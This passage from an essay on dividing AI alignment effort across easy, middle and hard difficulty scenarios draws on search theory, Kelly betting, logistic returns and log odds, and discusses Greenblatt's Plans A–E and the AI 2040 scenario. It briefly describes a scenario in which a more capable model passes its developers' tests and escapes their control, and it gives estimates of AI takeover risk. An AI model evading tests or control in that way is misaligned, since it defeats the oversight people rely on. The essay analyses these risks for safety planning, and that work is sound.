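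- p_i · s_i′(x_i) = λ in every scenario that receives effort, and
- p_i · s_i′(0) ≤ λ in every scenario that receives none.

λ (lambda) is how much one more unit of budget would add to S. Under this rule, a likely and terrible scenario can still get no effort if the first unit spent on it would add less to S than the last unit spent elsewhere.

The rule for problems of this kind goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who in 1946 wrote up the US Navy's wartime studies of searching at sea. Engler (1970) sets out Koopman's simplest model in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. A target, such as a submarine or a downed pilot, is in one of two regions, with a known probability for each, and the searcher has a fixed length of track to divide between them. If the target is in a region of area A, the chance of finding it there is 1 − exp(−W·L/A), where L is the length of track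 in that region and W is the width the searcher can sweep. This chance never reaches 1, because a searcher on a random path keeps crossing water she has already covered.

This search problem closely resembles alignment. Only one region holds the target, just as only one difficulty scenario is true, and searching the wrong region finds nothing. In Koopman's solution, a region should get no effort unless its probability per unit of area is high enough. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended the theory to searches in which the chance of detection doesn't follow an exponential curve, as in prospecting for minerals or oil.

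Koopman also showed that if a searcher who hasn't found her target gets extra time and divides it optimally, her total time in each place matches the plan she would have made with the full budget from the start. Similarly, when safety research has diminishing returns, a larger budget is never a reason to take effort away from a scenario, as long as the probabilities and return curves stay the same.

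### When proportional allocation is best

Proportional allocation satisfies this rule only in a special case. The best-known example comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who can bet over and over and reinvest what he wins. To make his money grow as fast as possible in the long run, he should maximise the expected logarithm of his capital at each bet. If horse i pays z_i dollars per dollar staked and he puts a share x_i of his money on it, he maximises the sum of

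p_i · log(x_i · z_i) = p_i · log(x_i) + p_i · log(z_i)

The payout z_i appears only in the last term, which the gambler's choice cannot change. The marginal return on horse i is p_i / x_i, so the marginal returns are equal when each x_i equals p_i. As Kelly remarked, the gambler therefore ignores the posted odds when placing his bets.

*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example in which three horses have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of winning and pay $100, $10 and $1.50 per dollar. The Kelly gambler stakes 10%, 30% and 60% of his money on them, even though bets on the favourite lose money on average. He still stakes only 10% on the outsider if its payout rises to $1,000. An investor who cared only about her average winnings would put everything on the outsider at either payout.

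In this comparison, payouts roughly correspond to how much research achieves in a scenario, so a Kelly bettor would ignore the information a research funder most needs. Kelly's bettor ignores payouts because he reinvests his winnings. Kelly wrote that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payout. Kelly's reason for ignoring payouts doesn't apply to alignment, because an irreversible loss rules out any later bets.

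Proportional allocation could still be right if the returns to research were themselves logarithmic, so that s_i = a_i + b · log(x_i) with the same b in every scenario. The constants a_i could differ, so survival could start out much more likely in one scenario than in another. If b also differed, each scenario's share should be proportional to p_i times its own b.

### A worked example

Other return curves lead to very different splits. Suppose a funder has 10 units of effort and thinks each scenario has a probability of one third. In each scenario, x units of effort raise the chance of survival by

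g · (1 − exp(−k·x))

where g is the most that research could ever add and k determines how quickly it gets there. This has the same form as Koopman's search curve. The values of g and k below are invented.

| Scenario | Largest possible gain, g | k | Effort needed for half of that gain | Best share of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.4 units | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 units | 7.8 |
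| Hard | 0.9 | 0.02 | 35 units | 1.5 |

The best split adds 19.5 percentage points to S. Equal shares, which are also proportional shares here, add 15.9. The best split gives the easy scenario little effort because research can raise its chance of survival by at most five points. The hard scenario has the most room for improvement, but progress there is so slow that 1.5 units raise its chance of survival by less than three points.

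If the funder put all 10 units into the middle scenario, she would add 19.0 points, only half a point less than the best split. Getting the small shares exactly right therefore matters little in this example.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. The first 6.6 units should all go to the middle scenario, and the easy one should start to receive some after that. Once the total passes about 8.3 units, returns in those two scenarios have fallen so far that the hard scenario should get nine tenths of every further unit. With a budget of 20 units, it would get about 10.5.

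The best split is also very sensitive to k. If k in the hard scenario is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the hard scenario should get about 5.8 of the 10 units, the middle one 4.2 and the easy one none. The gain in S rises to 27.5 points. If the funder kept the original split because she wrongly believed that k was 0.02, she would gain only 22.8 points. She would lose less by planning for 0.1 when k was really 0.02, gaining 17.7 points instead of 19.5.

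If she considers the two values equally likely, she should average the two return curves to find the best split, which would give the hard scenario about 4.7 units. That is much closer to 5.8 than to 1.5, because neglecting the hard scenario would lose more if k is high than attending to it would gain if k is low.

Changing the probabilities can move the split as much. With k back at 0.02 and probabilities of 60% for the hard scenario and 20% for each of the others, the hard scenario would get about 5.6 units. But a probability of one third can at most triple, whereas an estimate of k could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. How much a given effort would achieve in each scenario is the least known input and can change the split the most.

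The closest thing to evidence on what extra effort achieves is a set of rough judgements by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, effort makes a large difference, but his figures average over every degree of difficulty, and dividing a budget requires knowing how much effort achieves at each one.

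Experience may not settle the question quickly, because a failed project is ambiguous evidence. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality to a problem of unknown difficulty. An approach that fails may have been a bad idea, or it may have needed more work because the problem is hard. In Wu's model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. Similarly, when an alignment researcher's method fails, the cause could be a low k or just a poor method.

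### When a little effort achieves nothing

The curves in the example are steepest at the start, but research could instead have S-shaped returns. A campaign to stop the development of dangerous AI, for instance, may achieve almost nothing until it has persuaded enough governments, and then succeed quite suddenly. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/w))

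where m is the effort that gives a 50% chance of survival and w determines how gradual the climb is. Each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, which some people propose as a goal in its own right. What it adds to the probability of survival is proportional to s · (1 − s). This is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1%, so a small increment of effort is worth about 25 times more at 50% than at 1%.

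On a curve like this, following the equal-marginal-return rule can lead to the worst possible split. Suppose there are only two scenarios, each with a probability of one half, and both have a logistic curve with m = 10 and w = 2. The total chance of survival is then:

| Total effort | All in one scenario | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 25% | 8% |
| 20 units | 50% | 50% |
| 30 units | 50% | 92% |

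Marginal returns are equal whenever the two scenarios get equal effort. But with 10 units, an even split leaves both scenarios well short of the steep part of the curve, and no other division does worse. Putting all 10 units into one scenario is better because it gets that scenario halfway up the curve. With 30 units, there is enough for both scenarios, and an even split is best. When returns are S-shaped, funders therefore have to compare whole plans, because checking small changes won't reveal that a large one would help.

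S-shaped returns favour concentrating a small budget on one scenario and make token efforts hard to defend. A company that spends 2% of its budget on the hard scenario just to have some work there may gain no safety from it, unless that work adds to what others are doing or serves another purpose, such as detecting that alignment is hard.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The logistic example assumes that the funder knows roughly how much effort the problem needs, but in alignment she doesn't. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt examined this uncertainty in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumed that a problem has a difficulty D, such that D units of effort solve it and anything less achieves nothing. For someone who doesn't know D, the expected benefit rises gradually with effort instead of jumping at a known threshold,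 because each additional unit has some chance of being the one that reaches D.

How gentle the slope is depends on what she believes about D. For problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt suggests a log-uniform distribution as an approximation. This gives equal probability to each tenfold range between a lowest plausible difficulty, a, and a highest, b. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

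log(z/a) / log(b/a)

If b is ten thousand times a, each doubling of total effort adds log(2)/log(10,000), or about 7.5 percentage points, whether the total goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units or from 100,000 to 200,000. The value of a single extra unit is 1/(z · ln(b/a)), so it halves each time the total, z, doubles.

Suppose the difficulty of alignment lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million person-years, an invented range that includes the earlier rough estimates for steam-engine safety and Apollo. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the work to date at about 10,000 person-years, the middle of its estimate. If that work hasn't solved the problem, the difficulty must be above 10,000 person-years, which leaves three orders of magnitude. Doubling the total work then has a 10% chance of success, and adding 1,000 person-years has about a 1.4% chance.

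That post's guess that alignment is 10% to 20% done would put the total at 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. On the log-uniform assumption, there is only a one-in-three chance that the total is below 100,000, so the guess relies heavily on judgement about how alignment research is going, beyond the fact that nobody has finished it. Such judgement is risky when a problem has several parts because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, a single part can contain nearly all of the difficulty. Progress on the others may then be a poor guide to how much work remains.

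His model also assumes that the problem can be solved. When a reader asked about problems that might be impossible, he suggested estimating the value of the work as if success were possible, then multiplying by the probability that it is. If there is a one-third chance that alignment is unsolvable, the 7.5 points per doubling become 5. The formula also omits the risk that people mistake a failed method for a successful one and stop too early.

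This model gives proportional allocation its best defence because it produces the logarithmic returns that proportional allocation needs. If each scenario poses a separate problem whose difficulty is log-uniform over four orders of magnitude, then within those ranges b in s_i = a_i + b · log(x_i) is the same for every scenario, and giving each scenario a share equal to its probability maximises S. These assumptions are strong, since returns are zero until effort reaches the lowest plausible difficulty, and the ranges may not be equally wide. The x_i must also include all work done so far by anyone, so proportionality would apply to the whole field's accumulated effort, not to one organisation's budget.

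### Are the easier scenarios the best place to work?

In 2023, Olah argued for investing more in optimistic scenarios, mainly because he thought extra work there would achieve the most. He wrote that Anthropic could easily "grab probability mass" in these scenarios. Further work might, for example, raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%, and he called this "the most efficient option on the present margin". He also thought the easier methods would be building blocks for work on harder scenarios.

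The logistic curve gives him some support. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.7. The same multiplication raises a 1% chance only to 1.7%, and a 90% chance to about 94%. If a given amount of work has the same effect on the odds in every scenario, it raises the chance of survival much more in a world that starts at 20% than in one that starts at 1% or 90%.

Nobody knows whether it has the same effect. Olah's example gives the size of the improvement but not the amount of work it would take. If the same work could raise the chance of survival in a hard world from 5% to 20%, perhaps by giving governments convincing evidence of danger, it would achieve more there if both worlds were equally likely. A starting point of 20% also doesn't fit Anthropic's published optimistic scenario, where survival may already be 95% likely, making a ten-point gain impossible. His argument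 is therefore best read as a case for working on scenarios of medium difficulty.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from January 2026, disputes the idea that the easiest worlds are nearly safe. Hubinger had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he did not expect failure in such a world, and the essay describes two ways it could happen. In one, developers align a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous and then build a much more capable successor. Their methods fail on the successor, and although some more work would have fixed them, the new model gets past their tests and escapes their control first. In the other, a company knows how to align its system but skips the work because it fears that a competitor will build one first or because its chief executive wants power.

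The essay's 10% estimate of the chance of failure assumed that alignment methods carry over to far more capable systems. Its author thinks this is unlikely, arguing that people can't predict the properties of a system that can out-think them. The essay's claim that people would probably die even in an easy world depends on that judgement, which is very uncertain. If existing methods stay reliable as models improve, the easy scenario is fairly safe even by the essay's own estimate.

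The essay's conclusion strengthens the case for working on easy worlds, because if they are more dangerous, effort there can prevent more harm. In the three-scenario example above, if research could add up to 30 points in the easy scenario instead of five, with everything else unchanged, the easy scenario would get 3.5 of the 10 units, the middle one 6.5 and the hard one none.

Better training methods do little to prevent a disaster that happens because a company was in a hurry or had only one attempt. Work that makes developers test each new model before building the next, or that reduces the pressure to race, would help. The value of k could be quite different for that work than for technical research, so "effort in the easy scenario" is too broad a category for estimating returns.

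### Counting what others already do

The return on one organisation's work depends on how much everyone else has done. A reader of Olah's reply made this point when he said that a full calculation would have to include how neglected each kind of research is. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, often use a formula with three factors for this, which *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out:

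marginal impact = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the value of solving another 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit would increase the resources already spent, so it falls as the total rises. The formula that multiplies these three factors is true by definition, whatever the shape of the return curve. The log-uniform model also implies that tractability stays roughly constant as resources grow, which does not follow from the definitions alone. Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a similar formula from his own model in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, a follow-up to his first essay.

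The original three-scenario example shows how much neglect can matter. Suppose other organisations have already put 8 units into the middle scenario, 1 into the easy one and none into the hard one, and a new organisation has 1 unit to allocate. It should put the whole unit into the hard scenario, where it would add 0.59 points to S, compared with 0.47 in the middle scenario. This is true even though the best plan for all 10 units gives the hard scenario only 1.5. If the new organisation ignored the others' work, it would choose the middle scenario, because a first unit achieves by far the most there. Small organisations will often have little reason to spread their effort, because they cannot use up the best opportunity on their own.

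Applying this to real organisations requires a count of the people working in the field. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. If technical staff kept growing by about 21% a year, the field's accumulated effort would double roughly every three and a half to four years. With difficulty spread over four orders of magnitude, each doubling would add 7.5 points.

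The entries in McAleese's table add up to about 120 people at organisations he classifies under interpretability, but only eight at active organisations in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Theoretical work of this kind might matter most if alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough. About 80 of the non-technical staff work for groups he labels as advocacy.

These numbers are rough because McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low, since he had revised his figures for earlier years upwards. Others thought his counts of 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low. Even so, the field is small by any reasonable count. Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic,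 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

A bigger problem is that McAleese's categories are research fields, not difficulty scenarios. He puts all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research, and interpretability could help in both the middle and the hard scenario. His table therefore can't supply the values of x_1, x_2 and x_3. It can show a very large gap, such as the one between interpretability and agent foundations, but not whether more work in the neglected field would achieve anything. Organisations also differ in what they do well. A company that trains advanced models can study them in ways an advocacy group cannot, so it may be right for the company to work in a crowded field if its k there is unusually high.

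If returns are S-shaped, neglect can even be a reason not to contribute, because a small contribution achieves most when others have already brought the total close to the threshold. On the logistic curve used above, with m = 10 and w = 2, one more unit raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point when others have contributed 2 units, and by about 12 percentage points when they have contributed 9.5. An organisation that expects such a curve should look for an existing effort that is nearly big enough to succeed, or recruit partners before starting a new one.

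## Favour the scenarios where effort matters most, without assuming them true

If people will almost certainly lose in the hard scenario whatever they do, extra effort there changes little, so by the rule of equal marginal returns they should plan for the scenarios in which they can still win. Suppose a team thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard and a 30% chance that it is of middling difficulty. A year of work on the hard scenario would raise the chance of surviving it by 0.1 percentage points, and a year on the middling scenario would raise the chance of surviving that one by 2 points. (The numbers here and in the other worked examples below are invented.) Weighted by the team's probabilities, work on the hard scenario adds 0.07 points to S, the total chance of survival, and work on the middling one adds 0.6. The team should work on the middling scenario, although it is probably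 not the true one.

The arithmetic is sound, but people can easily move from thinking "my work matters only if alignment isn't hard" to thinking "alignment isn't hard". Much of the debate about planning under bad odds is about this mistake.

### Playing to outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, planning around the cases that can still be won is called playing to your outs. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) explains that a player who is far behind almost always fails if she gives in to the temptation to limit her losses. She does better to ask which cards she might draw, or her opponent might fail to draw, that would still let her win. These are her outs, and she plans for one of them even if it is unlikely.

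Suppose she has 40 cards left in her deck, and two of them would win the game next turn if she has saved her resources for them. If she saves, she wins with probability 2/40, or 5%. If she spends everything on defence, she lasts a few more turns but wins 1% of the time. She should save, even though she will lose 19 games out of 20, and she doesn't have to believe that she will draw the right card to do so.

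Ladish was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who had argued on April Fools' Day 2022 that humanity should try to die "with dignity". Ladish took the argument as mostly serious. He thought they were recommending the same strategy, but he found Yudkowsky's name for it demotivating because it suggests accepting death. He also warned against taking the card game too literally. The real situation is too complex for anyone to wait for a particular card, so playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Outs could include alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give people more time.

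Several commenters thought the analogy was still misleading. A Magic player knows her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be a small part of the total. Suppose a plan adds 4 percentage points to the chance of survival by a route its author can see, but closes off routes worth 6 points that nobody has thought of. Its author would count a gain of 4 points, when the plan actually lowers the chance of survival by 2.

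One commenter noted that an out may simply be that things are less bad than they look, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any desperate gamble. Another doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, who might each pursue a different out and get in one another's way. A further worry was that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who misapplied the advice could outweigh the good done by many who applied it well.

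Ladish accepted this as a legitimate concern but thought a bigger problem was that people weren't trying to come up with good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing constantly that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. This was one conversation, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was.

The objection about unknown outs seems right to me only for some kinds of action.

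A researcher who picks one method to study leaves almost all other options open, but trying to sabotage a rival or force through a rushed law could rule out many of them.

### Weighting a scenario and assuming it true

Some people go further than Ladish and argue that they should act as though their scheme will work, because everyone dies anyway if it fails. This is conditioning on a scenario, which differs from weighting scenarios by leverage. A planner who weights scenarios maximises S, keeping all three probabilities in the sum, while one who conditions on the middle scenario sets p_2 to 1 and maximises s_2 alone.

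The two planners often do the same research. In the opening example, both would spend the year on the middle scenario. They disagree when an action has effects in more than one scenario. Suppose that sharing a powerful model with many outside researchers would raise the chance of survival by 10 points in the middle scenario, which has a probability of 0.3, and lower it by 5 points otherwise. The planner who weights scenarios calculates 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 and declines. The one who conditions sees a gain of 10 points and goes ahead. (If survival were already almost impossible in the other scenarios, there would be less to lose there.)

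They also respond differently to evidence. If tests start to suggest that alignment is hard, the first planner can move effort, but the second can't do so without being inconsistent, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1.

Yudkowsky opposes acting as though a favoured scheme will work, and most of his arguments apply only to conditioning. The clearest is that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they reason that everyone is doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If five such assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%. People who make them one at a time don't see how unlikely the combination is, because each looks like an even bet. As with the conditions in Google's plan, the combined chance is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together,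 but people who don't notice that they are making them are unlikely to have checked.

These percentages also limit how much the work can achieve. Work that helps only if all five assumptions hold can add at most 3 percentage points to S, even if it turns certain loss into certain survival in that case. Work that needs only one of them to hold could add up to 50.

This helps to explain Yudkowsky's remark that, if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could only ever make one such bet. Someone who multiplied the probabilities of all her assumptions at the start could justify two or three such bets, though, if the work would be effective enough. But Yudkowsky observes that people who reason this way usually don't notice they are doing it, let alone keep count, so a limit of one is a sensible safeguard.

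A planner who weights scenarios has already multiplied by these probabilities, so the argument gives her no reason to change course. Ladish expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one of them while considering the rest unlikely. If a plan has five independent conditions, each 50% likely, raising one to 60% adds about 0.6 percentage points to the plan's chance of success. If the plan had only two such conditions, the same improvement would add 5 points. The work has some value either way, but the planner has a good reason to look for plans with fewer conditions.

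She could also look for plans that cover several possible futures. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens considers a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher the broadest published plan, because it sets out four scenarios and examines how people might reach a good outcome in them.

Yudkowsky also argues that worlds in which humanity survives don't look like the ones people wish for. He imagines people who kept facing their actual situation until something unexpected went their way, and then had the resources and good sense to use it. Some helpful surprise is much more likely than the particular one that somebody has bet on. If twenty independent developments could each rescue the situation, and each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. Someone who had prepared for only one of them would have a 1% chance of seeing it happen. This is a strong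 argument against staking everything on a specific miracle, and a reason for a planner who weights scenarios to give more credit to work that would be useful after many different surprises, such as training capable researchers or building trust between companies and governments.

One of his arguments directly affects how to weight scenarios. He thinks that in a field as treacherous as alignment, a scheme that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has essentially none, because so many unforeseen things go wrong. If he is right, people greatly overestimate the leverage of their favourite schemes. Suppose that 2 of every 100 proposed schemes would work, and that a researcher approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. On average she approves 1.8 good schemes and 19.6 bad ones, so a scheme she approves has only about an 8% chance of working, which is far lower than it appears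 but not zero. A planner who weights scenarios should therefore discount her estimates, most heavily where nobody has been able to test anything.

Finally, Yudkowsky says that desperate schemes are usually harmful, since the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed otherwise. The schemes also take resources away from more realistic work. A planner who weights scenarios can account for both harms, which she would leave out if she assumed her scheme would work.

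### Log odds of survival as a goal

Yudkowsky proposed a unit for measuring progress when the chance of survival is very low. People should count gains in humanity's log odds of survival,

log(S / (1 − S))

With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% gains about one bit, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%, though the second adds more than 160 times as many percentage points.

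For a single decision, a planner should choose the same allocation whether they want to maximise S, the total chance of survival, or the log odds of S. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures rank every option in the same order.

The allocation can change if she calculates log odds separately in each scenario and then adds them up, weighted by probability:

L = p_1 · log(s_1 / (1 − s_1)) + p_2 · log(s_2 / (1 − s_2)) + p_3 · log(s_3 / (1 − s_3))

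The marginal return on effort in scenario i is now p_i · s_i′ / (s_i · (1 − s_i)), using natural logarithms. This is the ordinary marginal return, p_i · s_i′, multiplied by about 100 when the chance of survival is 1% and by only 4 when it is 50%. This weighting therefore moves effort towards scenarios that are nearly hopeless or nearly safe.

On the logistic curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds, so the marginal return becomes p_i / w_i, however much effort a scenario has received. In the earlier example, two equally likely scenarios both have m = 10 and w = 2, and there are 10 units of effort to divide. Putting everything into one scenario gives log odds of 0 there and −5 in the other, which average −2.5. An even split gives −2.5 in both. The two plans have the same average log odds, although the first gives a 25% chance of survival and the second only 8%.

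Adding up log odds can even favour a plan with a lower overall chance of survival. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be middling or hard. One plan gives a 10% chance of survival if it is middling and 0.1% if it is hard, or about 5% overall. Another gives 2% in both cases. The first plan's average log odds are about the same as those of a flat 1% chance, so a planner who compared plans by log odds would choose the second and lower the overall chance of survival from about 5% to 2%.

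She might also prefer not to know which scenario is true. Before she finds out, the first plan's score is the log odds of a 5% chance. If she calculates the score after finding out, its expected value is only the log odds of a 1% chance, even though the overall chance of survival hasn't changed. (When the chance is above 50% in every scenario, the effect reverses and finding out raises the expected score.) This would be a bad incentive for any organisation that has to discover how hard alignment is.

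Log odds can still be useful for tracking progress within one scenario. Suppose the chance of survival there is 0.1% and ten projects would each double the odds. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point and looks almost worthless on its own. All ten together raise the chance to 51%, with the last adding 17 points. Someone who judged each project by its immediate effect on probability would never start. Measured in log odds, each project adds one bit, so she can see that the early projects matter, provided that the later ones follow. If only two of the ten ever happen, the chance rises to just 0.4%, and the effort would probably have done more good in another scenario.

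A commenter on Ladish's post offered a more psychological defence. When every plan seems to have a 0% chance of success, people can't compare plans by their odds, but they may still be able to tell which is more "dignified". This defence works only if the plans that seem more dignified also give a better chance of survival, which nobody has tested.

### When leverage favours the hard scenario

Weighting by leverage doesn't always lead people to the easier scenarios. Some researchers have compared

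p(hard) × what they can achieve if alignment is hard

with

p(easy) × what they can achieve if alignment is easy

and decided to keep working on hard alignment. They think the hard scenario is probable enough, and their own ideas for it promising enough, that its product is larger.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard. Working on the hard scenario would raise the chance of survival by 1 point if alignment is hard, while spending the same time on the easy scenario would raise it by 3 points if alignment is easy. Weighted by probability, work on the hard scenario adds 0.8 points to the overall chance of survival and work on the easy one adds 0.6. She should therefore choose the hard scenario, even though her leverage there is only a third as large. If she thought the chance that alignment is hard was 70%, the easy scenario would be the better choice, at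 0.9 points to 0.7. The hard scenario is the better choice when the odds of hard against easy are higher than the ratio of leverage, which is 3 to 1 here.

For this comparison to work, "what they can achieve" has to mean the gain from their own extra effort, not the total room for improvement in the scenario. A mathematician with an unusual approach to the hard problem may achieve much more on it than an average researcher would with the same effort.

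Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a prominent example. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Someone could choose this work without thinking that today's methods will probably fail. It is enough that failure is reasonably likely and few others are preparing for it.

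One person may work on easy alignment because they think the evidence makes the easy scenario likely, while another may think it unlikely but believe that nothing can be done in the hard one. Both should take account of new evidence about difficulty, but the second person could be right to carry on even if the easy scenario became less likely, as long as the hard one remained hopeless.

### Greenblatt's plans, sorted by political will

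Greenblatt has applied this kind of reasoning to a different set of scenarios. His Plans A to E, published in October 2025, are sorted by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the risk of misaligned AI:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
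- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. It tries to hand work over quickly to AI systems it can trust, even if the process is rough.
- In Plan D, the company's leaders mostly don't support such efforts. A small team, perhaps ten people, does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to create some political will.

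He estimated the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Yet he concluded that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, which fall between the safest and the most dangerous.

The reason is easier to see in symbols. Let q_j be the probability that the world follows plan j, and r_j the risk of takeover if it does. The total risk is the sum of q_j · r_j over all the plans, and a small change in it is approximately

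the sum of q_j · (change in r_j) + the sum of r_j · (change in q_j)

The part before the plus sign comes from making a given plan safer, and the part after it from moving the world from one plan to another.

Suppose Plan D has a 40% probability and Plan A has a 10% probability. Reducing the risk within Plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, lowers the total risk by 1.8 percentage points. Reducing the risk within Plan A by a tenth lowers the total by only 0.07 points, because Plan A is both unlikely and already fairly safe. Plan E has the most risk left to remove, but better safety methods achieve little if nobody uses them. Plans C and D carry substantial risk and also have people inside the companies who would use new methods, which is why Greenblatt stresses the role of company staff and leaders.

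Making a better plan more likely can reduce risk as much as making an existing plan safer. On his 2025 figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.38 points, about the same as making Plan D one point safer. Shifting a point from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 0.3. In 2026 he raised his risk estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%, so shifting a point from D to A now lowers the total by only 0.26. If his figure for Plan E still holds, a one-point shift from having no safety team at a company (Plan E) to having a small one (Plan D) now reduces risk slightly more than a one-point shift from a small team to an international agreement (Plan A).

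People can change political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do, whereas research can only reveal how hard alignment is. A planner who treats the low political will in Plan D as fixed is therefore conditioning on an unfavourable scenario and overlooks the value of making a better one more likely.

### Recommending an unlikely plan

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, released in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a version of Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow down, make nearly all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. It also describes other futures, including an indefinite halt called Plan S.

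*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports co-author Eli Lifland's estimates of what would happen if people attempted each plan from early 2029. "Takeoff" here is the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assigned to each plan happening.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Probability of the plan |
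|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme to gain time | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

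The authors recommend Plan A, though they consider it among the least likely plans to happen. They avoid the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky attacked, because they don't assume it will happen. They call it a recommendation and not a prediction, give their odds against it, and describe what the other plans would lead to. They are playing to an out in Ladish's sense, since they hope that publishing a detailed plan will make it more likely.

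Lifland's figures suggest that each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 percentage points and the chance of a great future by 0.32. Survival is only part of the case for Plan A. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, 58% of the surviving worlds under Plan A are great ones, compared with 40% under Plan D.

Extra time doesn't seem to explain all the differences between Lifland's estimates. Takeoff takes only about a month longer in Plan C than in Plan D, yet his estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25% to 40%. He must be giving considerable weight to what the company does with its lead, which supports Greenblatt's earlier interest in company staff. Going from Plan C to Plan A lengthens takeoff by about five years and raises Lifland's estimate by another 32 percentage points.

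These are rough judgements, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. His 75% risk of takeover under Plan D is well above Greenblatt's 45%, although their definitions of the plan differ somewhat. Christiano and Wiblin put the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Lifland and Greenblatt agree that Plan A is much safer than Plan D, and Lifland is confident of that.

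That agreement may not extend to people who think alignment is harder. All these figures average over the difficulty scenarios, and extra time may be worth very different amounts in each. Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely and the risk of takeover is as follows:

| Scenario | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
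| Hard | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Average | 53% | 34% | 19 points |

In this example, 70% of the benefit of Plan A comes from the middle scenario. Someone who was nearly certain that alignment is hard would expect little from ten years of careful work and might put her effort into Plan S instead. Supporters of a controlled slowdown and supporters of a halt therefore disagree mainly about how much each additional year raises the chance of success. Surveying well-informed people could show where they disagree, but their answers would still be opinions about a kind of system that nobody has built.

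### Short and long timelines

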